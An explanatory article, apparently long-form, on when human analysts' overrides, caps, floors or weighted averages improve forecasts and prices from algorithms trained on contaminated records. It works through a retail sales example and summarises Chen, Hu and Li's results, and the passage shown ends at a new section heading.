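# When a human should override an algorithm trained on contaminated data

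## The algorithm, the analyst and the bad records

Retailers, petrol stations and holiday-flat landlords use algorithms to turn past records into a recommended number, such as next week's sales of a product or tomorrow's price. In many of these businesses, a human analyst sees the number before it takes effect and may change it. Any change, however small, is an override.

It is hard to know in advance whether overrides will help. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues say human intervention in algorithmic pricing has an ambiguous effect on a firm, because people can bring in knowledge the algorithm lacks and stop the consequences of a flawed optimisation, but can also be overconfident about their own pricing. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people used algorithmic recommendations more when they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final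 decisions worse.

An algorithm with clean data and a suitable model gets closer to the right answer as records accumulate, and eventually an analyst has little to add. But if the records consistently err in one direction, the algorithm settles on a wrong answer, and a fallible person can sometimes do better.

### A chain that forecasts weekly sales

In this example, a retail chain forecasts how many units of each product a store will sell in a week. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

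A product's correct forecast is the average number of units the store would sell if the same week could be repeated many times. Across the chain's products, correct forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so a correct forecast of 12 is as common as one of 60 or 95. Ordinary noise makes sales in any single week vary around the correct forecast with a standard deviation of 10 units, so sales fall within 10 units of it in about two weeks out of three.

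The algorithm learns from records of past weeks, and one record in ten is wrong. In those weeks the till system counted some sales twice, so the record overstates sales by 50 units, though real double counting would vary in size. The fault is equally likely to affect any product in any week, and the data don't show which records are wrong.

The correct decision, written x*, is the one with the lowest loss, such as the correct forecast or the price that earns the most profit. Overrides are hard to judge mostly because neither the algorithm nor the analyst observes x*.

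Loss measures how bad it is to decide differently from x*. For forecasts the usual measure is squared error, so a forecast 3 units off has a loss of 9 and one 6 units off has a loss of 36. Expected loss is the average loss over the cases that might arise. Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike, though a grocer may mind an empty shelf more than a few unsold yoghurts. The basic reasoning about bounds works for any loss that never falls as a decision moves further from x* in either direction.

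Even the correct forecast usually differs from actual sales. If x* is 60, sales could easily be 48 or 71, and the squared error of a forecast of 60 averages 100, the variance of the noise. The noise adds the same 100 to every forecast's average squared error, so a loss measured from x* leaves it out.

### Why more records do not remove the error

Expected squared error has two parts. Bias is the gap between the average recommendation and x*. Variance measures how much the recommendation would jump about if the algorithm learned from a different batch of records of the same kind. The two add up exactly:

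expected loss = bias² + variance

Suppose the algorithm forecasts a product by averaging its past records. Each record equals x*, plus that week's noise, plus 50 if the till system double-counted. The average therefore equals x*, plus the average noise, plus 50 times the fraction of double-counted records. As records accumulate, positive and negative noise cancel, so the average noise approaches zero. The fraction of double-counted records approaches one in ten, so the recommendation approaches x* + 50 × 0.1, or x* + 5. This lasting error of 5 units is the contamination bias, written δ.

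Double counting also makes the recommendation more variable, because a small batch may by chance contain several bad records or none. Noise alone gives each record a variance of 100, and double counting adds 225 (0.1 × 0.9 × 50²). If the errors in the records are independent, the variance of the average is 325 divided by the number of records.

| Records per product | Expected loss, clean records | Bias², contaminated | Variance, contaminated | Expected loss, contaminated |
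|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 3.25 | 28.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.33 | 25.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.03 | 25.03 |

Ten times the data cuts the loss to a tenth if the records are clean, but contamination keeps the loss from falling below 25. At just 13 records per product, bias already accounts for half of the expected loss, and nearly all the data the chain collects after that only makes the estimate more precise around the wrong number.

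A more elaborate method does not by itself avoid this error. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, would forecast sales from features such as price and season. If the double counting occurs regardless of those features and the formula includes a constant term, the fitted constant will be 5 units too high, and so will every forecast.

The excess is also hard to see. For a product with x* = 60, the algorithm recommends 65. The store sells 65 or more in about three weeks out of ten, so the number doesn't look odd to an analyst who sees only the recommendation. The analyst might question an entry of 110 if they looked at the raw records.

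### Kinds of bad records

Double counting contaminates the outcomes that the algorithm learns to predict, and stock-outs can too. For example, a product sells out on Thursday, the till shows no sales for the rest of the week, and someone fills the gap with a guess that others later mistake for a measurement.

Contamination can also affect the inputs the algorithm uses to make predictions. Suppose the chain forecasts sales from the number of visitors, and a sensor at the door sometimes counts staff as customers. In training, these errors obscure the relation between visitors and sales. On the day of the forecast, they can make the prediction wrong even if the training went perfectly. If a store sells one unit for every ten visitors and the formula correctly reflects this, a visitor count that is 50 too high makes the forecast 5 units too high.

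A constant error in the sales records affects the forecasts, but a constant error in the visitor counts does not. If the sensor adds 50 visitors every day, both in the past records and in today's reading, the fitted constant absorbs the excess and the forecasts are unaffected. If the till adds 5 units to every sales record, every forecast is 5 units too high.

Both kinds of error can be accidental or deliberate. The till fault is accidental, so an auditor who checks a random sample of records against receipts can estimate how often it occurs and how large the errors are. A store manager who reports extra sales to secure larger deliveries will put the false entries where they change the forecast most or where auditors seldom look, so a sample that measures an accidental fault well may miss them. The errors in the running example are accidental.

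Two numbers describe them. The share p is the fraction of records that are wrong, here 10%, and the size b is how far each wrong record is off, here 50 units. In this simplest case the contamination bias is their product:

δ = p × b = 0.10 × 50 = 5

Many other combinations give the same δ, such as one record in a hundred with 500 extra units or one record in two with 10 extra units. With plenty of data, these two have the same effect on a plain average. They look very different to a person who inspects the records, because an entry of 560 is conspicuous for a product that usually sells 60, while an entry of 70 is not. They also affect a robust estimator such as the median differently, since a few extreme records can move it only a little.

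The total error can be concentrated in one group of cases, as well as in a few large errors rather than many small ones. Suppose the chain has the same number of double-counted records, but they all belong to one fifth of its products, so that half of the records in that fifth are wrong. If the algorithm forecasts each product from its own records, its forecasts are 25 units too high for those products and correct for the rest. The average bias across the chain is still 5, but the average loss is 125 (one fifth of 25²) instead of 25, because squaring gives large errors more weight. An analyst who knows which products are affected has far more to gain from overriding their forecasts, and nothing to gain from overriding the rest.

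### Three forms of override

In the earlier example with evenly spread errors and ample data, the algorithm recommends 65 for the product with x* = 60. If the analyst doesn't override that forecast, the loss is 25.

The analyst can replace the recommendation with a number of her own. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models the pricing of holiday lets this way. The human accepts the recommended price with a probability that depends on the circumstances, and otherwise substitutes one that does not incorporate the recommendation. A probability of one means full delegation, and a probability of zero means the human sets every price.

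The analyst can keep part of the algorithm's recommendation by averaging its number with her own, either equally or with more weight on one.

In clipping, the analyst sets a cap, a floor or both instead of making a forecast. A recommendation outside these limits is moved to the nearest one, and any other is left unchanged. Ningyuan Chen, who studies such rules at the University of Toronto, gives a pricing example in Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*. A manager believes that today's price should be 3% to 7% above yesterday's, the algorithm recommends a 10% increase, and the price goes up by 7%. The cap is binding here because it changes the recommendation. If the algorithm had recommended 5%, the manager's range would have had no effect.

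The table applies each form to the forecast of 65 for three analysts with different estimates. Each analyst sets a cap 5 units above their own estimate, and averaging means taking the midpoint. The loss is in brackets.

| Analyst's own estimate | Replace | Average | Clip to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (cap 62) | 57 (9) | 61 (1) | 62 (4) |
| 48 (cap 53) | 48 (144) | 56.5 (12.25) | 53 (49) |
| 72 (cap 77) | 72 (144) | 68.5 (72.25) | 65 (25) |

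The analyst who is only 3 units off improves the forecast by any of the three routes. At an estimate of 48, replacement gives a very poor forecast, but the average still beats the algorithm because the analyst errs downwards and the algorithm errs upwards, so their errors partly cancel. At an estimate of 72, both err upwards and nothing cancels. The cap does no damage there because it is above the algorithm's recommendation and leaves it unchanged. A cap that high misses a chance to correct the algorithm, but one set too low would reduce good forecasts as well as bad ones.

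A single product is not enough to rank the three forms, because the ranking depends on how the analyst's errors are distributed across all products and how often they go in the same direction as the algorithm's. The analyst's independence from the bad records matters a good deal. If she learned what normal sales look like from reports built on the same double-counted data, her estimates will include some of the same 5-unit error.

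The arithmetic in the running example also treats the records as fixed, but in live use an override can change later records. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, reports as one of the main findings that managers who override a price change the demand data the algorithm later uses to update its recommendations.

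### Where the formal question comes from

Ningyuan Chen, Ming Hu and Wenhao Li posed the question mathematically in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, a November 2022 preprint. A consulting project on retail fuel pricing prompted the work. Software recommends a price at the pump, and a station manager who knows the local market may disagree. Managers usually have the authority to override, Chen told Rotman Insights Hub, "but they're not sure if they're more right than the AI".

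In the model, an algorithm recommends a number, and an analyst sets a cap, a floor or both. The final decision is the recommendation clipped to that range. For instance, a station manager might require a markup between 10 and 30 cents a litre, whatever the software proposes. The analyst's bound need not come from data, and it may be wrong.

Chen, Hu and Li found that a human bound usually brings no benefit when the algorithm approaches x* as its data grow. The algorithm's expected loss shrinks towards zero, as in the clean column of the first table, so to help, the bound would have to become more accurate at the same pace or almost always leave x* inside the permitted range. They also identified three situations in which a bound can help however much data there is: the algorithm lacks competitors' prices, it fits a demand curve of the wrong shape, or its records are contaminated.

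In that last situation, Chen argues in Rotman Insights Hub, people are still better than software at telling which data are reliable and at spotting extreme outliers. The mathematical derivations assume a bound of a given quality and calculate its effect on expected loss. They do not test Chen's claim, so how good real managers' bounds are is a separate, empirical question. The article's broader claim, that human and algorithm together do better than either alone, also goes beyond the derivations, in which a badly placed bound makes the decision worse.

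## When an override lowers expected loss

A cap improves some decisions and worsens others. Chen, Hu and Li derived an exact formula for the net effect without assuming anything about the analyst's skill.

### The exact benefit of a cap

Call the algorithm's recommendation a and the analyst's cap u, and write L(a) and L(u) for the loss of deciding on each. Where the cap doesn't bind, the benefit is zero. Where it binds, the benefit is L(a) − L(u), which is negative when the cap is the worse of the two numbers. Averaging over all cases gives

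benefit of the cap = avg[ L(a) − L(u) ; a > u ]

Here avg[ … ; condition ] is an average over all cases, with cases that fail the condition counted as zero. The cap's accuracy matters only where the cap binds. For example, a cap of 500 on a product that sells 60 a week is very inaccurate but adds no loss, because it doesn't bind.

The table applies the formula to five products from the retail chain. The algorithm was trained on many contaminated records, so each forecast is 5 units too high.

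| Correct forecast x* | Recommendation | Cap | Decision | Loss without cap | Loss with cap | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 62 | 62 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 45 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 30 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 80 | 85 | 72 | 72 | 25 | 64 | −39 |

The cap binds on four products, with an average benefit of 6 on those four and 4.8 across all five, so expected loss falls from 25 to 20.2. Three caps helped and one hurt, but that count is a poor guide to the total. If the analyst had capped the last product at 65 instead of 72, three caps would still have helped and one would still have hurt, yet expected loss would have risen to 52.4.

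The same accounting applies to other overrides. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (Cadahia Delgado, 2026) analyses a pricing system that sometimes blocks its own optimiser's recommendation and keeps the current price. Blocking beats accepting every recommendation only if the blocked price changes would have lost money on average. In one simulated market, the system cut the probability of a harmful price change from 36% to 4%, but it earned less than it would have by accepting every recommendation. It also blocked price changes for 87% of the products whose response to price could be identified from the data.

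### Caps above and below the correct decision

A cap that is never below x* cannot raise the loss in any case. It changes the decision only when the recommendation exceeds the cap, and lowering the decision to the cap then brings it closer to x* without passing it. This requires only that the loss never falls as the decision moves away from x* in either direction.

The argument can fail when the loss has more than one low point. Suppose a shop earns most at a price of 1.99, almost as much at 2.99, and little at 2.50, because customers respond to familiar prices. A cap of 2.50, which is above the best price, would lower a recommendation of 2.99 to 2.50. The price would then be closer to the best one, but the shop would earn less.

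An analyst can always avoid harm by setting the cap very high, but then it rarely binds. Most of the benefit comes from caps close to x*, and a fallible analyst who tries to set one there will sometimes set it too low. Under squared error, a binding cap helps whenever it is closer to x* than the recommendation is, even if it is below x*. In the table, the product with a correct forecast of 20 has a cap of 18, which is 2 units too low, while the recommendation was 5 units too high.

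Price matching is another example. In Rotman Insights Hub, Chen suggests using the algorithm's price if it is below the market average and the market price otherwise. The market price then acts as a cap, which the manager can set without a forecast.

A hypothetical shop sells 100 units a day, minus 2 for every dollar it charges, plus 1 for every dollar its only rival charges. Its algorithm does not account for the rival's price and recommends $39.

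| Rival's price | Shop's best price | Revenue at best price | Revenue at $39 | Revenue if the shop matches the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $31.25 | $1,953 | $1,833 | $1,875 |
| $20 | $30.00 | $1,800 | $1,638 | $1,600 |

In both rows the rival's price is below the shop's best price, so matching it sets the price too low. Matching still does better than the algorithm when the rival charges $25, but worse when the rival charges $20. The two do equally well when the rival charges $22. Chen, Hu and Li derive a threshold of this kind for two competing firms whose sales depend linearly on both prices.

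### Two tests for a cap that may be too low

When a cap binds, x* can lie in three places relative to the cap and the recommendation.

| Order from lowest to highest | What the cap does | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| x*, cap, recommendation | Reduces an overestimate | Never raises it |
| Cap, x*, recommendation | Turns an overestimate into an underestimate | Can go either way |
| Cap, recommendation, x* | Makes an underestimate worse | Never lowers it |

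Chen, Hu and Li's Proposition 1 gives two tests, which amount to a pessimistic and an optimistic way of adding up these cases. The loss at x* counts as zero, as in the running example.

The pessimistic count gives the cap no credit for reducing overestimates while staying above x*. It also charges the cap's full loss whenever the cap is at or below x*, even if the cap doesn't bind or the recommendation was already too low. If the cap comes out ahead on these terms, it certainly doesn't raise expected loss. This is the sufficient condition:

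avg[ L(a) ; a > x* and u ≤ x* ] ≥ avg[ L(u) ; u ≤ x* ]

In the cases where the cap is at or below x*, the algorithm's loss from overestimating must be at least as large as the cap's loss.

The optimistic count ignores the damage a cap does to recommendations that were already too low. It also treats every cap above x* as if it had removed the whole of the algorithm's overestimate. A cap that comes out behind even on these terms raises expected loss, so every beneficial cap must meet the necessary condition:

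avg[ L(a) ; a ≥ x* ] ≥ avg[ L(u) ; u ≤ x* and a > x* ]

The left side is now the algorithm's entire loss from overestimating, and the right side is the loss that remains when a cap lowers an overestimate to below x*.

For the five products, the sufficient condition fails because 10 is less than 13.6, and the necessary condition holds because 25 is greater than 13.6. The caps lowered expected loss by 4.8, but we could not have determined that from the two conditions alone.

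Both conditions become simpler if the cap and the recommendation are independent, meaning that for a given x* the error in one gives no clue to the error in the other. An analyst who sets caps from knowledge of the store, before seeing the forecast, may come close to this. The sufficient condition becomes

avg[ L(a) ; a > x* ] ≥ average of L(u) among the cases where u ≤ x*

How often the cap is too low has dropped out, because it multiplies both sides equally. All that counts is how bad a low cap is when one occurs. The necessary condition becomes

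avg[ L(a) ; a ≥ x* ] ≥ avg[ L(u) ; u ≤ x* ] × probability that a > x*

These versions are easier to check against a firm's history. The exact formula requires the losses from both the recommendation and the cap for the same decision, but a firm normally sees the result of only one. If independence holds, the firm can use the algorithm's results from some periods and the analyst's from others. It still has to estimate which decisions were above x*, which is hard when nobody observes x*.

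Chen, Hu and Li show in an extension that the general conditions also hold on average across products or weeks with different correct decisions. An analyst would have to apply the simpler versions within groups of similar cases, because the correct forecast, the recommendation and the cap may all rise together, for example before a public holiday.

### A cap and a floor together

A floor f works like a cap in reverse: it can hurt only when it is above x*. Since no recommendation can be both above the cap and below the floor, the benefit of a range is a simple sum:

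benefit of the range = avg[ L(a) − L(u) ; a > u ] + avg[ L(a) − L(f) ; a < f ]

A range that always contains x* therefore never raises the loss. For ranges that sometimes miss it, Proposition 2 adds up the two sides in the same way. The sufficient condition concerns cases where a bound is on the wrong side of x*. In those cases, the algorithm's total loss from errors that the bound could have reduced must be at least the total loss at the bounds. The necessary condition is that the algorithm's total expected loss is at least the loss that remains when a bound moves a recommendation past x*, from either direction.

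A range can pass the sufficient condition even if one of its bounds would fail alone, because a good cap can make up for a bad floor. Suppose the cap in a station manager's markup range lowers expected loss by 6 and the floor raises it by 2. The range lowers expected loss by 4, but dropping the floor would lower it by another 2. Reviewers should therefore judge the two bounds separately.

### How much room clean data leaves

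Chen, Hu and Li apply their conditions to an algorithm that forecasts by averaging clean records. In the running example, this algorithm has an expected loss of 1 with 100 clean records. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely and equally large, so overestimates account for half of that loss, or 0.5.

If the cap is independent of the records, it helps if its mean squared shortfall, over the cases where it falls below x*, is at most 0.5. This condition is sufficient, and it allows the analyst's low caps to be too low by about 0.7 units (root mean square) on a product that might sell 60 a week.

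The necessary condition uses a shortfall term averaged over all cases, counting the shortfall as zero where the cap is above x*. The algorithm is too high half the time, so the condition becomes 0.5 ≥ 0.5 × shortfall term. If the term exceeds 1, the cap raises expected loss.

The next table gives the exact expected loss for a cap that is always the same distance from x*, assuming bell-shaped noise.

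| Position of the cap | Expected loss, 100 clean records | Expected loss, 10,000 clean records |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 units above x* | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1 unit above x* | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Exactly at x* | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 1 unit below x* | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 2 units below x* | 4.04 | 4.00 |

The best fixed cap is x* itself, with no safety margin, and the benefit shrinks as the cap moves away from x* in either direction. This is Chen, Hu and Li's Corollary 1, and it holds for any loss that never falls as the decision moves away from x*. An analyst can't use this result to choose the cap, since x* is unknown. But the table shows that a cap that is too high forgoes a gain of at most 0.5, while the damage from one that is too low grows with the square of its distance from x*.

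Low caps can raise the average loss even when they are rare. Suppose an analyst leaves 99 products out of 100 alone and puts a cap 3 units too low on the last one. The shortfall term is only 0.09 (one hundredth of 3²), which easily satisfies the necessary condition. But the loss on that product rises from 1 to about 9, and the average over all 100 products rises from 1 to about 1.08, because the 99 untouched products bring no offsetting benefit. This case violates the sufficient condition, which uses the mean squared shortfall over the low caps alone, here 9. Chen, Hu and Li use a more extreme version of this case to show that no fixed multiple of the shortfall term could replace the sufficient condition.

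With 10,000 clean records, the algorithm's expected loss is 0.01, and both thresholds shrink by a factor of 100. The cap is sure to help only if its mean squared shortfall is at most 0.005, which corresponds to low caps being about 0.07 units too low. It does harm if the shortfall term exceeds 0.01.

Collecting a hundred times as many receipts doesn't make an analyst's knowledge of a store a hundred times better. An analyst whose caps are always 1 unit off, half of them too high and half too low, breaks even with 100 records, because the high caps lower expected loss by 0.24 and the low caps raise it by the same amount. With 10,000 records, the high caps almost never bind but the low caps almost always do, so using the caps raises expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.5.

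Even then, a cap that almost never falls below x* can help, but it can lower expected loss by at most 0.005. When contamination biases the algorithm, there is much more error for a cap to correct.

### Averaging the two numbers

If an analyst averages the algorithm's forecast a with her own forecast h, giving hers a weight w between 0 and 1, her decision is (1 − w)a + wh. Its error is the same weighted average of the algorithm's error and her own.

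Three quantities determine the expected squared error. A is the algorithm's mean squared error, H is the human's, and C is the average product of their errors. C is positive if the two tend to err in the same direction and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions. Squaring the combined error and averaging gives

expected loss = (1 − w)²A + w²H + 2w(1 − w)C

Without the override the expected loss is A. Subtracting A and collecting terms gives the change:

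change in loss = w²(A + H − 2C) − 2w(A − C)

The override helps when this change is negative. Dividing by w, which is positive, leaves the condition

w(A + H − 2C) < 2(A − C)

When the human's judgment fully replaces the algorithm's (w = 1), C cancels and the condition becomes H < A, so the human must be more accurate than the algorithm. When the two are averaged, giving some positive weight to the human's judgment always lowers expected loss if C < A, even if the human is much less accurate.

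In the running example with plenty of contaminated records, the algorithm is always 5 units too high and A is 25. The table shows four analysts who differ only in their average error. Each analyst's estimates have a standard deviation of 8.

| Analyst's average error | H | C | Weights that help | Loss at equal weights | Loss at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units too low | 73 | −15 | Below 0.63 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
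| None | 64 | 0 | Below 0.56 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| 2.5 units too high | 70.3 | 12.5 | Below 0.36 | 30.1 | 22.8 |
| 5 units too high | 89 | 25 | None | 41.0 | 25.0 |

All four analysts are less accurate than the algorithm, so none of them should replace it. Three can still improve its estimates if theirs are averaged in at a suitable weight. The analyst who has absorbed the full 5-unit excess can't help at any weight, because averaging leaves the shared error in place and adds her own scatter. If the algorithm instead has 10,000 clean records, A is 0.01, and the analyst with no average error lowers the loss only at weights below about 0.0003.

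*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the weights that minimise the error of a combination of two forecasts. The usual version, restated in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), assumes that neither forecast is biased. Machete (2011), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, justifies this assumption by saying that the modeller can always correct a bias.

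That justification fails when an algorithm's contamination is undetected, because nobody can subtract an unknown bias. A, H and C avoid this problem because they are based on whole errors, including bias. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) uses the same approach for any number of forecasts.

The condition can also be read in terms of changes to the forecast. A + H − 2C is the average square of the analyst's proposed change, h − a. A − C is the average product of the proposed change and the change the forecast needs, x* − a. Dividing A − C by A + H − 2C gives a slope that measures how much of a proposed change is warranted on average.

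For the analyst with no average error, the slope is 25/89, or about 0.28, so when she wants to lower a forecast by 10 units, it should typically fall by 2.8. The best weight to give an analyst's proposed change equals the slope, and any positive weight below twice the slope lowers expected loss. Replacing the forecast entirely means a weight of 1, so it lowers expected loss only if the slope exceeds one half.

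Cadahia Delgado derives the same threshold of one half for deciding whether to make a recommended price change or keep the current price, assuming that profit falls with the square of the distance from the best price. In simulated markets, the threshold correctly matched whether making the change would raise profit in 37 of 38 groups of cases. Cadahia Delgado derived the condition after running these experiments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. Outside a simulation, the slope can't be observed directly because it depends on the best price.

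Averaging can also make a good estimate worse. Ihsine and Ihsine compared recorded human estimates of the work required for 145 software projects with estimates from three statistical models. The human estimate was typically off by a factor of about 1.27. Giving it and the three models equal weight raised that to about 1.58, and the average did worse than the human estimate in all 100 random splits of the data.

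The models were so much less accurate than the human that giving them a combined weight of three quarters was far too much, even though the weak correlation between their errors and the human's, 0.31 to 0.34, might have suggested a gain from combining the estimates. When Ihsine and Ihsine instead chose non-negative weights from the errors on earlier test cases, the typical error was a factor of about 1.28, almost the same as for the human alone. On three other sets of projects, which had no human estimate, combining the models reduced the average error by 1% to 9%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

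## Setting a bound when recorded outcomes are wrong

When recorded sales are contaminated, some bias remains however many records the chain collects. A cap can continue to correct part of that bias, and the analyst can set the cap slightly too low without doing harm.

### Why least squares ends up too high by δ

Suppose the chain fits a formula that predicts sales from the number of visitors, w:

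correct forecast = β₀ + β₁w

The intercept β₀ is a constant, and β₁ is the number of extra sales per visitor. A sales record also contains ordinary noise, ε, and a recording error, B, which is 50 if the till double-counted and 0 if it didn't:

recorded sales = β₀ + β₁w + B + ε

With one record in ten wrong, B averages 5, which is δ. Moving this average from B to the intercept gives

recorded sales = (β₀ + δ) + β₁w + (B − δ) + ε

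The remaining error, B − δ, is 45 in one record out of ten and −5 in the other nine. It averages zero, so it acts like extra noise. As records accumulate, the fitted slope approaches β₁ and the fitted intercept approaches β₀ + δ, which makes every forecast 5 units too high.

Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs in their Lemma 2. The recommendation converges to the correct decision plus the average recording error δ, and the loss converges to δ². Since only the average matters, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If stock-outs also made one record in five 30 units too low, δ would be 5 − 6 = −1, so the bias would be much smaller even though many more records were wrong.

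The proof relies on the assumptions that the formula has an intercept and that the recording errors are independent of the inputs. Chen and colleagues don't state either assumption in the lemma itself.

A model without an intercept can fit the excess only by raising its slope. Suppose a store sells one unit for every ten visitors, and weekly visitor numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. A line forced through zero then has a slope of 0.1075 instead of 0.1. Its forecasts are correct when nobody visits and 7.5 units too high in the busiest weeks.

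The second assumption fails if, for example, the till double-counts only during promotions. Suppose half of all weeks have promotions and one in five records from those weeks is wrong. If the formula includes a term for promotions, its forecasts are 10 units too high for promotion weeks and correct for the others. The average excess is still 5, but the average loss is 50 instead of 25. *mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021), a guide to software that corrects measurement errors, derives the general result for two groups. If recording errors shift the outcomes by different amounts in the two groups, the estimated difference between the groups is off by the difference between the shifts.

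Nab and colleagues also show that errors proportional to the outcome change the slopes as well as the intercept. Real double counting would probably produce errors of this kind. A till that counts every sale twice adds 80 units to a week with 80 sales, but only 10 to a week with 10. If one record in ten is doubled this way, every forecast will be 10% too high.

Independence is a strong assumption for self-reported figures. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, compared the earnings German workers reported in a survey with those their employers reported to the social security system. Workers understated their earnings on average, and their errors were correlated with their true earnings and with other characteristics. The comparison treats the employers' figures as correct, and its findings about survey answers may not apply to till records.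 But a store manager who types in sales by hand could make errors that depend on the size of the number or the kind of week.

### The lowest cap that never hurts

In Proposition 5, Chen and colleagues give a condition under which a cap doesn't raise the loss for any product:

cap ≥ highest correct forecast − δ

The highest correct forecast in the running example is 100, so any cap of 95 or more meets the condition. The analyst can therefore set a cap below the correct forecast for some products, as long as it is never more than 5 units below.

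Without a cap, every forecast is 5 units too high. A binding cap is lower than the recommendation, so it leaves the decision less than 5 units too high. Since no correct forecast exceeds 100, a cap of 95 can't leave the decision more than 5 units too low. The error therefore never exceeds 5 units, and the loss never exceeds 25.

| Correct forecast | Recommendation | Decision with a cap of 95 | Error | Loss |
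|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 93 | 93 | +5 | 25 |
| 92 | 97 | 95 | +3 | 9 |
| 95 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 98 | 103 | 95 | −3 | 9 |
| 100 | 105 | 95 | −5 | 25 |

Any lower cap makes at least one forecast worse. For example, a cap of 94 makes the forecast for the product in the last row 6 units too low, with a loss of 36.

The guarantee assumes plenty of data, a highest correct forecast, and a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Suppose a grocer minds empty shelves more than unsold stock, so he doubles the squared error of an underestimate. A cap of 95 would then raise the loss on the last product from 25 to 50. The lowest cap that never increases the loss would rise to about 96.5, because an underestimate of 3.5 units now produces about the same loss as an overestimate of 5.

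### What different caps do to the average

A cap can worsen a few forecasts and still lower expected loss. A cap u binds on products with a correct forecast above u − δ, and on each of them it replaces a loss of δ² with (u − x*)². Averaging the difference over correct forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100 gives

benefit of the cap = [ δ²m + (2/3)δ³ − (1/3)m³ ] / 100

Here m is 100 − u, the distance from the cap up to the highest correct forecast. The formula applies to caps between δ and 100 + δ.

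| Cap | Share of products it binds on | Expected loss, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 or higher | 0% | 25.0 |
| 100 | 5% | 24.2 |
| 95 | 10% | 23.3 |
| 90 | 15% | 25.0 |
| 85 | 20% | 31.7 |
| 80 | 25% | 45.8 |

The best cap is 95, which lowers expected loss by 1.7. A cap of 90 leaves expected loss unchanged. It improves forecasts for products with correct values between 85 and 95 and worsens them for products between 95 and 100. It improves twice as many forecasts as it worsens, but the new errors are larger. A cap of 85 raises expected loss by 6.7, four times the reduction from a cap of 95.

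Under squared error, the best fixed cap equals the average correct value, x*, of the products it binds on. Raising the cap slightly raises every decision at the cap by the same small amount, which reduces the error where the cap is below x* and increases it where the cap is above. Each squared error changes in proportion to the gap between the cap and x*. Products where the cap only just binds don't affect the calculation, because there the cap equals the recommendation. The gains and losses therefore balance when the cap equals the average x*.

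A cap of 95 is right because it binds on products with correct forecasts between 90 and 100, which average 95. A cap of 85 is too low because it binds on products with correct forecasts between 80 and 100, which average 90. A cap of 100 is too high because it binds on products whose correct forecasts average 97.5. If there is only one correct value, the rule sets the cap exactly at x*, as in Corollary 1.

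An analyst can't compute this average from the contaminated records, but she could estimate it by checking a random sample of the capped products against receipts. If the correct sales in the sample average 90, she should raise a cap of 85.

In the running example, 95 is both the best cap on average and the lowest cap that never hurts. The two coincide because correct forecasts are evenly spread. Suppose instead that the chain has many slow sellers and few fast ones, with the number of products falling steadily to zero as the correct forecast rises from 0 to 100. The best cap is then 90. It worsens the forecasts for products with correct values above 95, but only one product in 400 is in that range. The benefit is also smaller because the cap lowers so few forecasts. Expected loss falls from 25 to about 24.7.

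### When more of the records are wrong

If four records in ten are wrong by 50 units, δ rises to 20 and the loss without a cap rises to 400.

| Cap | Share of products it binds on | Expected loss, δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or higher | 0% | 400 |
| 100 | 20% | 347 |
| 80 | 40% | 293 |
| 60 | 60% | 400 |
| 50 | 70% | 563 |

The best cap is now 80, which removes 27% of the loss, up from 7% when δ was 5. Helpful caps lie between 60 and 120, compared with 90 and 105 before. In general, when correct forecasts are spread evenly up to 100, helpful caps run from 100 − 2δ to 100 + δ, a range three times as wide as the bias.

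The wider range matters for an analyst who can't place a cap precisely. Suppose her cap always lands 10 units from her target, equally often too high and too low. If δ is 5 and she aims for 95, the cap lands at 105, which has no effect, or at 85, which adds 6.7 to expected loss. On average she raises expected loss by 3.3. If δ is 20 and she aims for 80, the cap lands at 90 or 70, and on average she lowers expected loss by 87, about four fifths of the reduction from a perfectly placed cap.

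When the bias is small, the analyst should aim higher. If δ is 5 and she aims for 105, her cap will be 115 or 95, and expected loss falls by 0.8 on average. Under Corollary 1, she needs no safety margin if she can place the cap exactly, but she does need one if she misses by 10 units in either direction.

### Why one cap leaves most of the error

Even the best single cap corrects little of the error, because it only affects products near the top. With δ at 5, a cap of 95 binds on a tenth of products and cuts their average loss from 25 to 8.3. The forecasts for the other nine tenths don't change. A product that should have a forecast of 30 still gets 35, and a cap low enough to fix that couldn't be applied to the whole chain.

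An analyst who can sort products into groups with similar sales can do much better. Suppose she divides the range from 0 to 100 into equal bands, puts every product in the correct band, and sets the best cap for each band.

| Width of each band | Number of caps | Expected loss, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 |

Proposition 5 applies within each band too, so a cap never hurts if it is no more than 5 units below the top of its band. For the band from 20 to 40, for example, the cap can be as low as 35.

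With ten bands, the best caps are at the midpoints and bind on every product, so the analyst replaces each forecast with the midpoint of its band. This takes detailed knowledge of the products. Chen and colleagues allow for bounds that change with the inputs but say that human knowledge is often not sophisticated enough to set them.

### Errors that grow or shrink with sales
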